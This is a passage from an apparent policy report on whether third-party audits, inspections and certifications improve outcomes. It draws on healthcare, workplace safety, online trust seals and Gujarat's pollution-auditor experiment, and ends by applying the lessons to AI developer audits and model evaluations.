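The programme's staff also argue that the link between standards and care gets stronger near the top of the scale, once a clinic has its basics in place. No facility in the trial reached the fifth level, so the trial doesn't rule this out. Facilities on higher levels did treat more of the undercover patients correctly, although they were no better at preventing infection. That comparison is open to selection bias, since a clinic with better-trained staff would probably reach a higher level and also treat more patients correctly.

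Scores rose enormously in the South African trial, but the researchers' other measurements were late and crude. The Tanzanian trial had excellent measurements, but its scores barely moved. Neither trial found much better care, and this shared result is more convincing because their weaknesses were nearly opposite.

### Government inspection in Kenya

A trial in Kenya shows what happens when outside inspectors can recommend closing a clinic, rather than just refuse it a certificate as an accreditor can. In *Randomized Regulation*, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2022) worked with the government on a new inspection system, which used a 471-item checklist, and tested it in a trial covering all 1,348 health facilities in three counties. Facilities without a valid licence or with very low scores faced immediate closure, and those with middling scores had three or six months to improve before the next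 visit.

The researchers grouped the facilities into 273 local markets, each a few kilometres across, and assigned whole markets at random. Assigning single clinics could have distorted the comparison, because a closure in one group could have sent patients to a clinic in the other. Inspectors covered 186 of the markets, and in 96 of them also posted a letter grade where patients could see it. The remaining 87 markets kept the old system, under which inspectors had inspected about 4 per cent of facilities a year.

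Three to eight months after the inspections ended, the researchers' own team scored every facility it could. The average score was about 35 per cent in the uninspected markets and 5.2 percentage points higher in the inspected ones. Private facilities gained more than public ones. Publishing the grades made no difference. Most of the gain came from facilities that improved, and very little came from bad ones closing.

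Some of this could have been for show, because a clinic could satisfy several items by pinning a page of instructions to the wall. Bedoya and colleagues therefore checked which items had changed. Compliance rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for buildings, equipment and supplies, but by only 3.5 points for written procedures, so the clinics had evidently spent money on physical improvements.

The researchers also observed more than 19,000 patient encounters and found no significant change in how often staff followed infection-control practices. They present this as good news because they had feared that clinics would neglect whatever the inspectors didn't score. But the result is less encouraging for anyone who hoped that better-equipped clinics would be safer. Staff had plenty of room to improve, since before the inspections they cleaned their hands on about 2 per cent of the occasions that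 called for it.

Nobody knows whether the inspections saved lives, because many deaths in Kenya go unregistered and existing records don't link deaths to particular clinics. Even with better records, the trial might have missed an effect on deaths. Bedoya and colleagues calculate that the programme could pay for itself by saving as few as nine lives over eight million visits, but that a trial would need more than a billion patients in each group to detect an effect that small.

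Inspection was much cheaper than SafeCare, at $495 per facility during the trial and an expected $285 or so on a larger scale. The researchers also report that licensed private and non-profit facilities in Kenya gained 8.8 points on the checklist, twice the gain in Tanzania. The comparison is rough, because the two programmes used different checklists and the Tanzanian comparison group had its own assessments. Still, it suggests that a credible threat can raise scores at least as much as mentoring.

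The threat of closure wasn't always credible. The government closed 24 per cent of the private facilities in the inspected markets at some point, but many reopened, often still without a licence. Closures that should have happened within a day took an average of 70 days. Because of delays, only 6 per cent of the facilities received all three planned inspections. A longer programme might achieve more, since scores rose further where inspections had started earlier. But the trial chose its 12 inspectors from the top performers on a training course, and a national scheme would have to hire many more.

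### Sepsis inspections in Norway

The Norwegian inspections were much narrower and looked at how emergency departments detected and treated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In severe cases, patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics quickly. Between April 2016 and March 2017, government teams that each included an independent senior hospital doctor inspected the emergency departments of 24 hospitals. They reviewed patients' records, spent two days interviewing staff and managers, and published a report. All 24 hospitals fell short in some way, most often by giving antibiotics late. Managers had to fix the problems, and the inspectors checked patients' records again eight and 14 months after the visit to see whether they had.

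Since the government wanted to inspect all these hospitals, the researchers couldn't leave any of them out as a comparison group. Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment*, used a stepped-wedge design instead. Every hospital gets the inspection, but chance decides the order. With three groups of hospitals, it looks like this:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
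|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Waiting | Inspected | Inspected | Inspected |
| Group B | Waiting | Waiting | Inspected | Inspected |
| Group C | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Inspected |

In periods 2 and 3, researchers can compare inspected hospitals with waiting ones on the same dates. If sepsis care is improving everywhere, perhaps because of a new guideline, both groups benefit and the difference between them still reflects the inspections. Researchers can't make this comparison in periods 1 and 4, because all the hospitals are in the same position. The Norwegian trial had six groups of four hospitals, each with a slot of about eight weeks.

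The inspections were associated with better care on five of 11 measures. The odds that a patient received antibiotics within an hour were 2.16 times as high afterwards. If 50 in 100 patients had received them in time before the inspections, for example, about 68 in 100 would have done so afterwards. Patients were also more likely to see a doctor in time, have a full set of vital signs taken, have a blood test for lactate (which helps to identify sepsis) and get proper monitoring. Husabø and colleagues note that three earlier randomised studies of outside assessment had found no improvement in patient care.

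Deaths within 30 days fell from 11.1 to 10.5 per cent after the inspections. Patients treated after the inspections were slightly older and more of them had organ failure, and once the researchers allowed for this, the odds of death were 19 per cent lower. When they also allowed for the calendar year, the odds were 25 per cent higher, with a confidence interval from 14 per cent lower to 80 per cent higher. The trial could not separate the effect of the inspections from whatever else was changing in Norwegian hospitals at the time, so the higher odds don't show that inspections cause deaths.

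The reason is that only 1,433 of the 7,407 patients arrived while some hospitals had been inspected and others were still waiting. Most of the rest came before all the inspections or after all of them, so for those patients the trial is little better than a before-and-after study. The same weakness affects the finding on antibiotics, although that improvement was much larger. The government also ran a voluntary programme to improve sepsis care during these years. The researchers checked whether hospitals that joined the programme had done better, and this made almost no difference to their estimates.

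Another weakness is that the inspectors collected the treatment data and knew which records came from before their visit. Record-keeping also improved, and the researchers assumed that a lactate test hadn't been done if the record didn't mention one, so a hospital could appear to improve just by writing more down. The researchers argue that this probably isn't what happened, because patients with gaps in their records also tended to wait longer for treatment. The finding on antibiotics is less affected by this problem, because the researchers left out patients with no recorded time instead of assuming a delay.

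One of the 11 measures got worse. Emergency departments became less likely to hand patients over to the rest of the hospital with a written note of their condition and what to do next. The inspectors had not emphasised this, and hospitals did not have to report on it afterwards. Husabø and colleagues suggest that this lack of attention may partly explain the decline.

### Deaths before and after accreditation in South Korea

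Studies without random assignment can use national records to count deaths among far more patients than randomized trials can. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (Chun, Lee and Lee, 2020) used such records for about 249,000 patients at 183 South Korean hospitals that gained accreditation in 2014. It compared deaths within 30 days of admission in the three years before and the three years after.

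| Deaths within 30 days | Before: first year | Before: second year | Before: third year | After: first year | After: second year | After: third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 7.6% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| Stroke from a blocked vessel | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Stroke from bleeding | 20.5% | 17.9% | 17.4% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 14.6% |

For all three illnesses, every year after accreditation was better than every year before it. If accreditation were the cause, it would have prevented roughly one death in six, which is a very large benefit.

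The yearly figures give reasons to doubt that accreditation caused the fall in deaths. The death rate for bleeding strokes had already fallen by three percentage points in the two years before accreditation, and hardly moved in the first year after it. The heart attack figures fit the accreditor's case better, because they were nearly flat before 2014 and then dropped. But the patients had changed too. The hospitals treated 30 per cent more heart attack patients in the later period, and the share aged 65 or over fell from 50 to 45 per cent. Younger patients are more likely to survive a heart attack, and the before-and-after comparison doesn't adjust for age. Chun and colleagues consider the two groups of patients similar, which seems to understate these differences.

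They did adjust for age and illness in a separate comparison between hospitals. The odds of dying from a heart attack were 84 per cent lower in hospitals that met the accreditor's criteria for patient care than in those that did not. Better care could not plausibly lower the odds that much, so other differences between the hospitals probably account for much of the gap. The first author worked for the institute that accredits Korean hospitals. The authors say their results don't establish that accreditation caused the fall in deaths.

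Researchers in Denmark have looked at treatment as well as deaths. Chun and colleagues cite Danish studies in which care for strokes, heart failure, stomach ulcers and several other conditions was better after accreditation than before. As in South Korea, care might have improved without accreditation.

### Did narrow checks work better?

| Study | What outsiders checked | Auditors' own measures | Other measures of care | Deaths | Main weakness |
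|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon and colleagues: trial, 20 hospitals | Broad: about 6,000 criteria | Up from 48% to 78%, no change in comparison group | One of eight indicators improved | Dropped from the study | Few hospitals, late first measurement |
| King and colleagues: trial, 237 facilities | Broad: 170 standards | 4.4 points higher | No clear improvement | Not measured | Clinics got only part of the programme |
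| Bedoya and colleagues: trial, 1,348 facilities | Broad: 471 items | 5.2 points higher | No significant change in infection control | No usable records | Few clinics had all their inspections |
| Husabø and colleagues: stepped-wedge trial, 24 hospitals | Narrow: sepsis care | Five of 11 measures improved | None | No clear change | Short overlap, inspectors collected the data |
| Chun and colleagues: before and after, 183 hospitals | Broad: 91 indicators | Not compared over time | None | Lower after accreditation | No comparison group |

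Only one trial found a clear improvement in how staff treated patients, and in that trial inspectors checked a single, clinically specific thing. Husabø and colleagues think this narrow focus partly explains the improvement. Doctors and nurses could see why the requirements mattered, and the inspectors gave each hospital figures on how its own patients had fared.

This is plausible, but one trial is very little evidence for it. If the breadth of a check made no difference, and exactly one of the four trials was going to find better care for some unrelated reason, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the trial of the narrow check.

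The difference in results could have several separate explanations. Norway's hospitals have far more money than clinics in Tanzania or Kenya, so a manager who learns that antibiotics are being given late can do something about it. Norway's inspectors also had legal power and returned twice to check the records. Legal power alone can't explain the difference, because Kenya's inspectors had it too and staff there still neglected to wash their hands. It might work in combination with repeated follow-up or adequate budgets, but no trial has separated the effects of these factors.

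The Norwegian trial also differs from the others in what the researchers measured. In all four trials, hospitals or clinics improved on what the auditors looked at. South African surveyors looked largely at systems and procedures, which improved, while Norwegian inspectors looked at how soon patients got antibiotics, which also improved. The sepsis inspections may have worked better because they checked the care patients received, in which case a broad scheme that did the same might work as well. Nobody sent undercover patients or independent observers into Norwegian emergency departments, so we also don't know whether care for other illnesses improved, worsened or stayed the same.

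A fairer test would vary only the scope of the inspection. A government could train one group of inspectors and send them to similar hospitals, each randomly assigned a check of either a few clinical hazards or the whole organisation. Separate researchers would then need to measure the same harms in both groups of hospitals, including some that neither kind of inspection covered.

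## Choosing what to audit: paperwork, hazards or results

Suppose a factory has a metal press that could crush a worker's hand. Under a management-system standard, an auditor checks whether the factory has procedures for managing safety and follows them. Managers must assess the risks of their machines, train staff, record accidents and act on what they learn. Under a hazard-specific standard, the auditor checks whether the press has a guard and stops when someone reaches in. Under an outcome standard, the auditor checks whether the number of injuries is below a limit.

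A factory could follow every procedure in a management-system standard, conclude from its own risk assessment that a press needs no guard, and still pass the audit. But such a standard can address hazards its writers never thought of, because it requires managers to look for hazards themselves.

A hazard-specific standard gives a clearer answer. The auditor can push a rod into the press and see whether the machine stops. But the factory will pass even if its workers are breathing a toxic solvent that isn't on the auditor's list, and the list may go out of date when managers buy new machines. The Norwegian sepsis inspections were largely hazard-specific, since inspectors checked how soon patients got antibiotics.

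An outcome standard leaves managers free to choose their methods, and it covers harm from causes nobody foresaw. But it detects a problem only after workers have been hurt, and luck affects the number of injuries. Suppose the limit is two injuries a year and injuries happen independently. A factory that averages 1.5 injuries a year would pass about 81 per cent of the time, but one twice as dangerous would still pass about 42 per cent of the time. Managers can also stay under the limit by recording fewer injuries.

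### Certified safety management and injuries

OHSAS 18001, for years the main international management-system standard for health and safety at work, is the basis for the newer ISO 45001. Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee responsible for ISO 45001, said in an interview for LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022) that certification does not require any particular level of safety.

For *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury figures that US workplaces had reported to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They wanted to know both whether safer workplaces sought certification and whether workplaces became safer after getting it. Some invented injury counts show how researchers can separate the two:

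| | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces that gain certification | 80 | 48 |
| Similar number of workplaces that never do | 100 | 75 |

After certification, the certified workplaces have 36 per cent fewer injuries than the others. But they already had 20 per cent fewer before it, which is a selection effect. Injuries in the other workplaces fell by a quarter over the period, say from 100 to 75. Without certification, we might have expected injuries in the certified workplaces to fall by the same proportion, from 80 to 60. They fell to 48, which is 20 per cent lower than expected. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences.

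Viswanathan and colleagues applied it to certified workplaces and similar uncertified ones. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses, and that certification was followed by a further 20 per cent reduction. The analysis covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. BSI and LRQA both sell certification, and BSI's title overstates the evidence.

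The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without certification. A company that seeks a certificate may also have just hired a better safety manager or replaced old machines, and either change could have reduced injuries on its own. Matching workplaces on their past records can't rule this out.

Employers also count their own injuries, and the choice of measure can affect the result. The Partnership for Work, Health and Safety, a research group at the University of British Columbia, evaluated a Canadian programme that certifies employers after a safety audit. In manufacturing, it reduced injuries that led to time off work by 25 per cent, but disabling injuries by only 11 per cent. Some employers may have given injured workers light duties instead of time off. This probably doesn't explain the American result, because Viswanathan and colleagues found that cases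 involving a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24 per cent. Those cases should have risen if employers had been using light duties to improve their figures.

A large Danish study found no such improvement after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' rate of severe accidents was 14 per cent lower than the other workplaces' two years before certification and 15 per cent lower three years after. If certification had cut the adopters' rate by a further 20 per cent, the gap would have grown to about 31 per cent. A small improvement is still possible, because both estimates are uncertain.

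Dyreborg and colleagues point out that the adopters may have been safer from the start or may have improved while preparing for certification. If preparation made them safer, a study that measures improvement only from the date of certification would miss much of the benefit. That could make the Danish result less discouraging, but it wouldn't explain why American workplaces, unlike Danish ones, improved further after certification.

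In Spain, certification was more common in dangerous industries. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a survey of 5,147 firms. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 in uncertified firms, but their rate of fatal accidents was more than ten times as high. Differences between industries could explain the higher fatal rate, since a building company has both more fatal hazards than an accountancy firm and more reason to show customers a safety certificate. The finding is also compatible with the American one, because dangerous industries may seek certification most often while the safer workplaces within each industry get it first. A buyer who compares certified firms with uncertified ones in other industries could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about either group.

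ISO 9001 is less directly concerned with safety, since it covers quality management. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that had adopted the standard with similar companies that had not, using a sample of nearly 1,000 in California. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Written procedures may help managers notice dangerous work even when their aim is to reduce defects, but this evidence is weak support for using a general management standard to prevent serious harm.

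### Government inspections for hazards

Government safety inspectors check workplaces against legal rules, many of which concern specific hazards such as unguarded machines. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that authorities had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces they had not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent in the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a confidence interval from 2.1 to 17.7 per cent. Injury costs fell by 26 per cent, and they found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

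Despite its title, this study was not a randomised trial. The authorities chose workplaces at random, but the researchers didn't know which others had been in the draw, so they used as a comparison group firms in the same industry and region that inspectors had not visited in the previous two years. The US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the study, therefore rates the evidence as moderate. It adds that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

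The same three researchers later studied a real lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over the year of the inspection and the following three years. The p-value was 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

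That figure understates the effect of an inspection, because about 20 per cent of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and 24 per cent of those not chosen were inspected within three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate in the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years, or 2.4 injuries. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 for each injury prevented. Even if each inspection prevented only 0.8 injuries, as in the more cautious analysis, the cost per injury prevented would be about $4,250.

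The 20 per cent fall after certification isn't comparable with the 9 per cent fall after inspection. Companies that sought certification wanted to improve, or at least to appear to, and may have worked on it for months, while the inspected companies had no choice. The comparison also isn't a clean test of management systems against hazard checks, because inspectors can issue fines and can ask to see the written safety programme that California requires employers to have.

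Research on what prevents accidents also suggests that hazard-specific standards can work. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found that engineering controls, which change the equipment or the workplace itself, reduce injuries more than other approaches do, especially when nobody at the workplace has to decide whether to use them. For example, a press that can't close on a hand protects even a worker who skipped the training. But the review also found strong evidence that changing a whole group or organisation works better than trying to change individuals' behaviour, so there is a case for auditing how managers run the workplace as well as the equipment they buy.

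### How a weak standard can attract worse firms

If a certificate is easy to get, untrustworthy firms may want it more than others do. Economists call this adverse selection. For example, a trust badge could greatly help an unknown shop that plans to sell its customers' addresses, while a well-known shop with loyal customers would gain little from it.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) gives an example. Websites could pay a company called TRUSTe for a privacy seal to display to visitors. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about their own practices. Its rules did not limit how much email a site could send or forbid spyware in its downloads.

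To find out how the sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, then scanned for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but the method didn't depend on anyone's opinion of TRUSTe.

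Of 924 popular sites with the seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the more than half a million without it. A certificate should raise our trust in a firm only if good firms are more likely than bad ones to hold it. This seal misled people because about 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy sites had it, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy ones.

The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests. The problem also seems to have grown. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which made it valuable to less trustworthy sites. The trend is less certain than the overall comparison, because measuring it requires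 assuming that sites had not changed their behaviour since joining.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without making the seal informative. If enough bad firms apply, a certifier can reject one applicant in eight and still certify a group that is worse than average. The required changes would also have to address the things that hurt users, and TRUSTe's standard was about privacy policies. Visitors who took the seal as a sign of general honesty were relying on something TRUSTe had not checked.

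BBBOnLine, which issued a competing seal, examined applicants in more detail, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. Edelman takes this as a sign that stricter checks help, which is plausible, but three sites are too few to show it. When Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine became unfavourable too, though it was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine was also slow to issue seals and eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

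The American study of OHSAS 18001 shows that a management-system standard doesn't have to attract worse firms. The certificates went to safer workplaces, even though no rule required them to be safe. One possible reason is that running a safety system takes much more work than TRUSTe membership did, and a well-managed factory finds that work easier.

### What a pass would mean for an AI developer

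ISO and IEC published a management-system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can seek certification, even a bank that only runs a chatbot. To be certified, an organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. A certificate means that an outside auditor found a working system for managing AI risks in the part of the organisation it covers. The standard does not require an AI model to pass any particular test for dangerous capabilities, so a certified company could still release a model that helps people make weapons.

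Many proposed AI audits would instead check a developer against a safety framework that it wrote itself. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how these frameworks typically work. The developer tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

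A pass in such an audit is useful evidence that the developer kept its promises, but whether a developer passes depends on what it promised. Suppose one company promises never to release a model that scores above 20 per cent on a test of weapons knowledge, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both release models that score 30 per cent, with the same safeguards. The first company fails its audit and the second passes, although their models are equally dangerous. If customers or regulators rewarded a pass, both companies would have a reason to promise less next time.

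Auditors can reduce this problem by judging the framework as well as compliance with it. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviews in which outside experts ask whether a test measures what the developer says it does. For example, a quiz about pathogens might only measure general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking competition might only measure skill at puzzles. Experts can also check whether the developer's conclusions follow from its results. But these reviewers work mostly from documents, which describe how safeguards should work, and the Forum acknowledges that this limits what they can learn about how safeguards actually perform.

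Model evaluations are closer to checking the guard on the press. A pass means the testers, with the time and access they had, could not get around the safeguards or make this version of the model do something dangerous. A fail is much stronger evidence, because a single success proves that it can be done. Suppose a safeguard fails on average once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who make 1,000 independent attempts have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures, but a million attempts by the public would produce about 1,000. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release. An evaluation of one model also can't show whether the company protects the model's files from thieves, which an auditor of its management system might check.

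### Are process standards the only workable kind?

Defenders of process standards, which tell an organisation what steps to take, can argue that nothing else is practical for AI yet. An outcome standard for catastrophes would be useless because they are too rare to count and too harmful to learn from by letting them happen. To be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of a catastrophe at a typical developer was below one in 1,000, we would need about 3,000 company-years without one, which would take ten developers 300 years.

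Hazard-specific standards have a different problem, which is that knowledge of the hazards is still at an early stage. The Frontier Model Forum says there are no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities and that assessors design their evaluations so differently that the results are hard to compare. If legislators wrote today's tests into law, developers might still be passing them long after the main dangers had changed. A process standard can require developers to keep looking for new dangers and to update their tests. Some evidence suggests that this approach suits complicated operations. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) found that safety and business performance improved after certification at 211 US manufacturers, and that the gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly linked.

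The argument is right that catastrophes are too rare to count, but this also makes it hard to tell whether a process standard prevents them. Researchers could study OHSAS 18001 because workplace injuries are common, but a system that prevents cuts and falls won't necessarily prevent an explosion. An AI developer could follow its procedures perfectly for years without anyone learning whether those procedures made a disaster less likely.

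But many of the failures that could lead to a disaster are common enough to measure. Testers can try thousands of times to get past a safeguard, or check whether an outsider can reach a model's files, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. Knowledge of AI's dangers is still new, which is a good reason to revise such tests often and to require developers to search for dangers the tests don't cover. It doesn't justify letting each developer choose all its own tests, since a developer that knows little about a danger may also choose a bad test for it.

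A scheme could therefore combine a management-system standard with a minimum set of hazard tests that an outside body chooses and updates. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that checking the developer's own work may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, with independent testing for those closer to it. This would save scarce experts' time, but the evidence of how far a model is from the threshold often comes from the developer's own tests. Outside testers would still need to examine at least a sample of the models that developers consider safe.

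## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

A scheme with a good standard can still fail if auditors don't report breaches for fear of losing a client. In most audit markets, the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor. An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, provides the best evidence of how much damage this arrangement does and whether a different one can undo it.

### The old audit market in Gujarat

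Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons and takes samples of waste water and boiler smoke.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The other rules looked strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and they could lose the certificate for filing false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

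Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit, but collecting and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the results. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but lost the case.

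### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
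3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These second measurements are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also did back-checks at some of these plants, without telling the auditors beforehand. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with real emissions under both systems.

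### What a pass was worth

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit for 73 per cent of plants, but only 19 per cent of the back-checks fell in that range. Auditors seem to have been inventing passing figures that were high enough to look believable.

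Suppose there are 100 such plants. Fifty-nine exceed the limit, and the auditors fail seven. Even if all seven deserved to fail, 52 of the 93 plants that passed were breaking the law:

52 ÷ 93 ≈ 56%

Overall, 59 per cent of plants were in breach, and knowing that a plant had passed its audit barely changed the chance that it was one of them. A pass would have been even weaker evidence if the auditors had mistakenly failed some compliant plants.

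Under the new rules, auditors became about 80 per cent less likely, across all the pollutants, to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. If every breach they reported was real, the share of passing readings that were really breaches fell from about 34 per cent under the old system to about 8 per cent under the new one. These percentages may not hold for every plant in the study, because the researchers chose the old-system plants for back-checks partly to include auditors who worked under both systems. Some false reporting continued. Auditors working under the new rules reported 39 per cent of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

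Several auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more breaches at plants they were assigned to than at plants that hired them. The new rules therefore changed how firms behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The size of this effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

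Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

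### Why the parts may not work separately

The researchers tested the new rules as one package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. Nobody can tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks or the bonuses.

The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, so the bonuses probably helped. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because something else could have changed at the same time. Higher fees alone probably didn't make auditors honest. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees more than the old one, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it. An auditor who expected nobody to check could have made more money by taking the higher fee and still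 inventing the readings.

Each part probably also depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when a central pool pays them. Random assignment stops plants from shopping around, but an assigned auditor can still take a bribe or skip the visit unless someone repeats the measurements. A government that sets up only a central pool therefore can't expect the results from Gujarat.

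Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warn that the effect might fade after the two years they studied, for example if the engineers who did the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### When customers shop for a pass

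Car owners have much the same interest in lenient tests as factory owners do. New York State relies on private garages to test cars' emissions, and a garage that passes a polluting car may win years of repair work from its grateful owner. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors within 0.2 miles passed a larger share of cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but only 7 per cent of cars failed. The researchers estimated that one extra competitor led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

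Competition seems to explain the higher pass rates better than the possibility that garages cluster where people look after their cars. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by a university or a police department, did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. The effect of nearby competitors was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, which were easier to pass fraudulently, and almost disappeared in newer ones. Garages in their first year of business, which badly needed customers, responded about four times as strongly to each competitor as established garages did.

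Because the price of a test was fixed, the garages competed by being lenient rather than by charging less. Fixing an auditor's fee is therefore not enough if clients can still choose the auditor. If governments attract more firms to AI auditing, the firms would bring more expertise, but developers who can choose among them may also find a lenient one more easily.

### Who pays in supply chains

As far as Duflo and colleagues knew in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly in every market. Supply-chain audits are at least a partial exception. Clothing brands and other buyers send auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories, and either the buyer or the factory pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers nearly 17,000 audits that one large firm carried out at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries.

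The average audit found 6.5 violations. Comparing audits of the same factory, the researchers estimated that auditors reported 5.9 when the factory or its agent paid, 8 per cent fewer than when the buyer paid. Auditors also reported 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. The researchers adjusted for how many audits each factory had already had, so improvement between audits doesn't fully explain the 4 per cent difference.

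Training mattered at least as much as payment. If a team's best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing firm's courses rather than two, the team would be expected to find about one more violation. Some missed violations are therefore probably honest oversights, which changing who pays would not prevent.

The 8 per cent difference is far smaller than the misreporting in Gujarat. One possible reason is that buyers usually decided who would pay, so the auditing firm had to keep the buyer happy even when the factory paid. Another is that auditors missed many violations whoever paid them. Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could compare the numbers of violations reported but couldn't tell how many there really were. They mention a factory in Pakistan where a fire killed hundreds of workers in 2012, a few weeks after auditors certified its working conditions. Locked emergency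 exits trapped some of the workers.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of an earlier version of the study on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents these results as support for rotating auditors and for not letting organisations pay their own. Both measures are reasonable, but differences of 4 and 8 per cent suggest that neither would do much by itself.

### Comparing the remedies

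| Remedy | Problem that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fees from a central pool | Clients can still avoid strict auditors | Someone must collect the money and set the right fee |
| Assignment by a regulator | Auditors may do poor work or take bribes | The regulator needs many suitable auditors and the skill to match them to clients |
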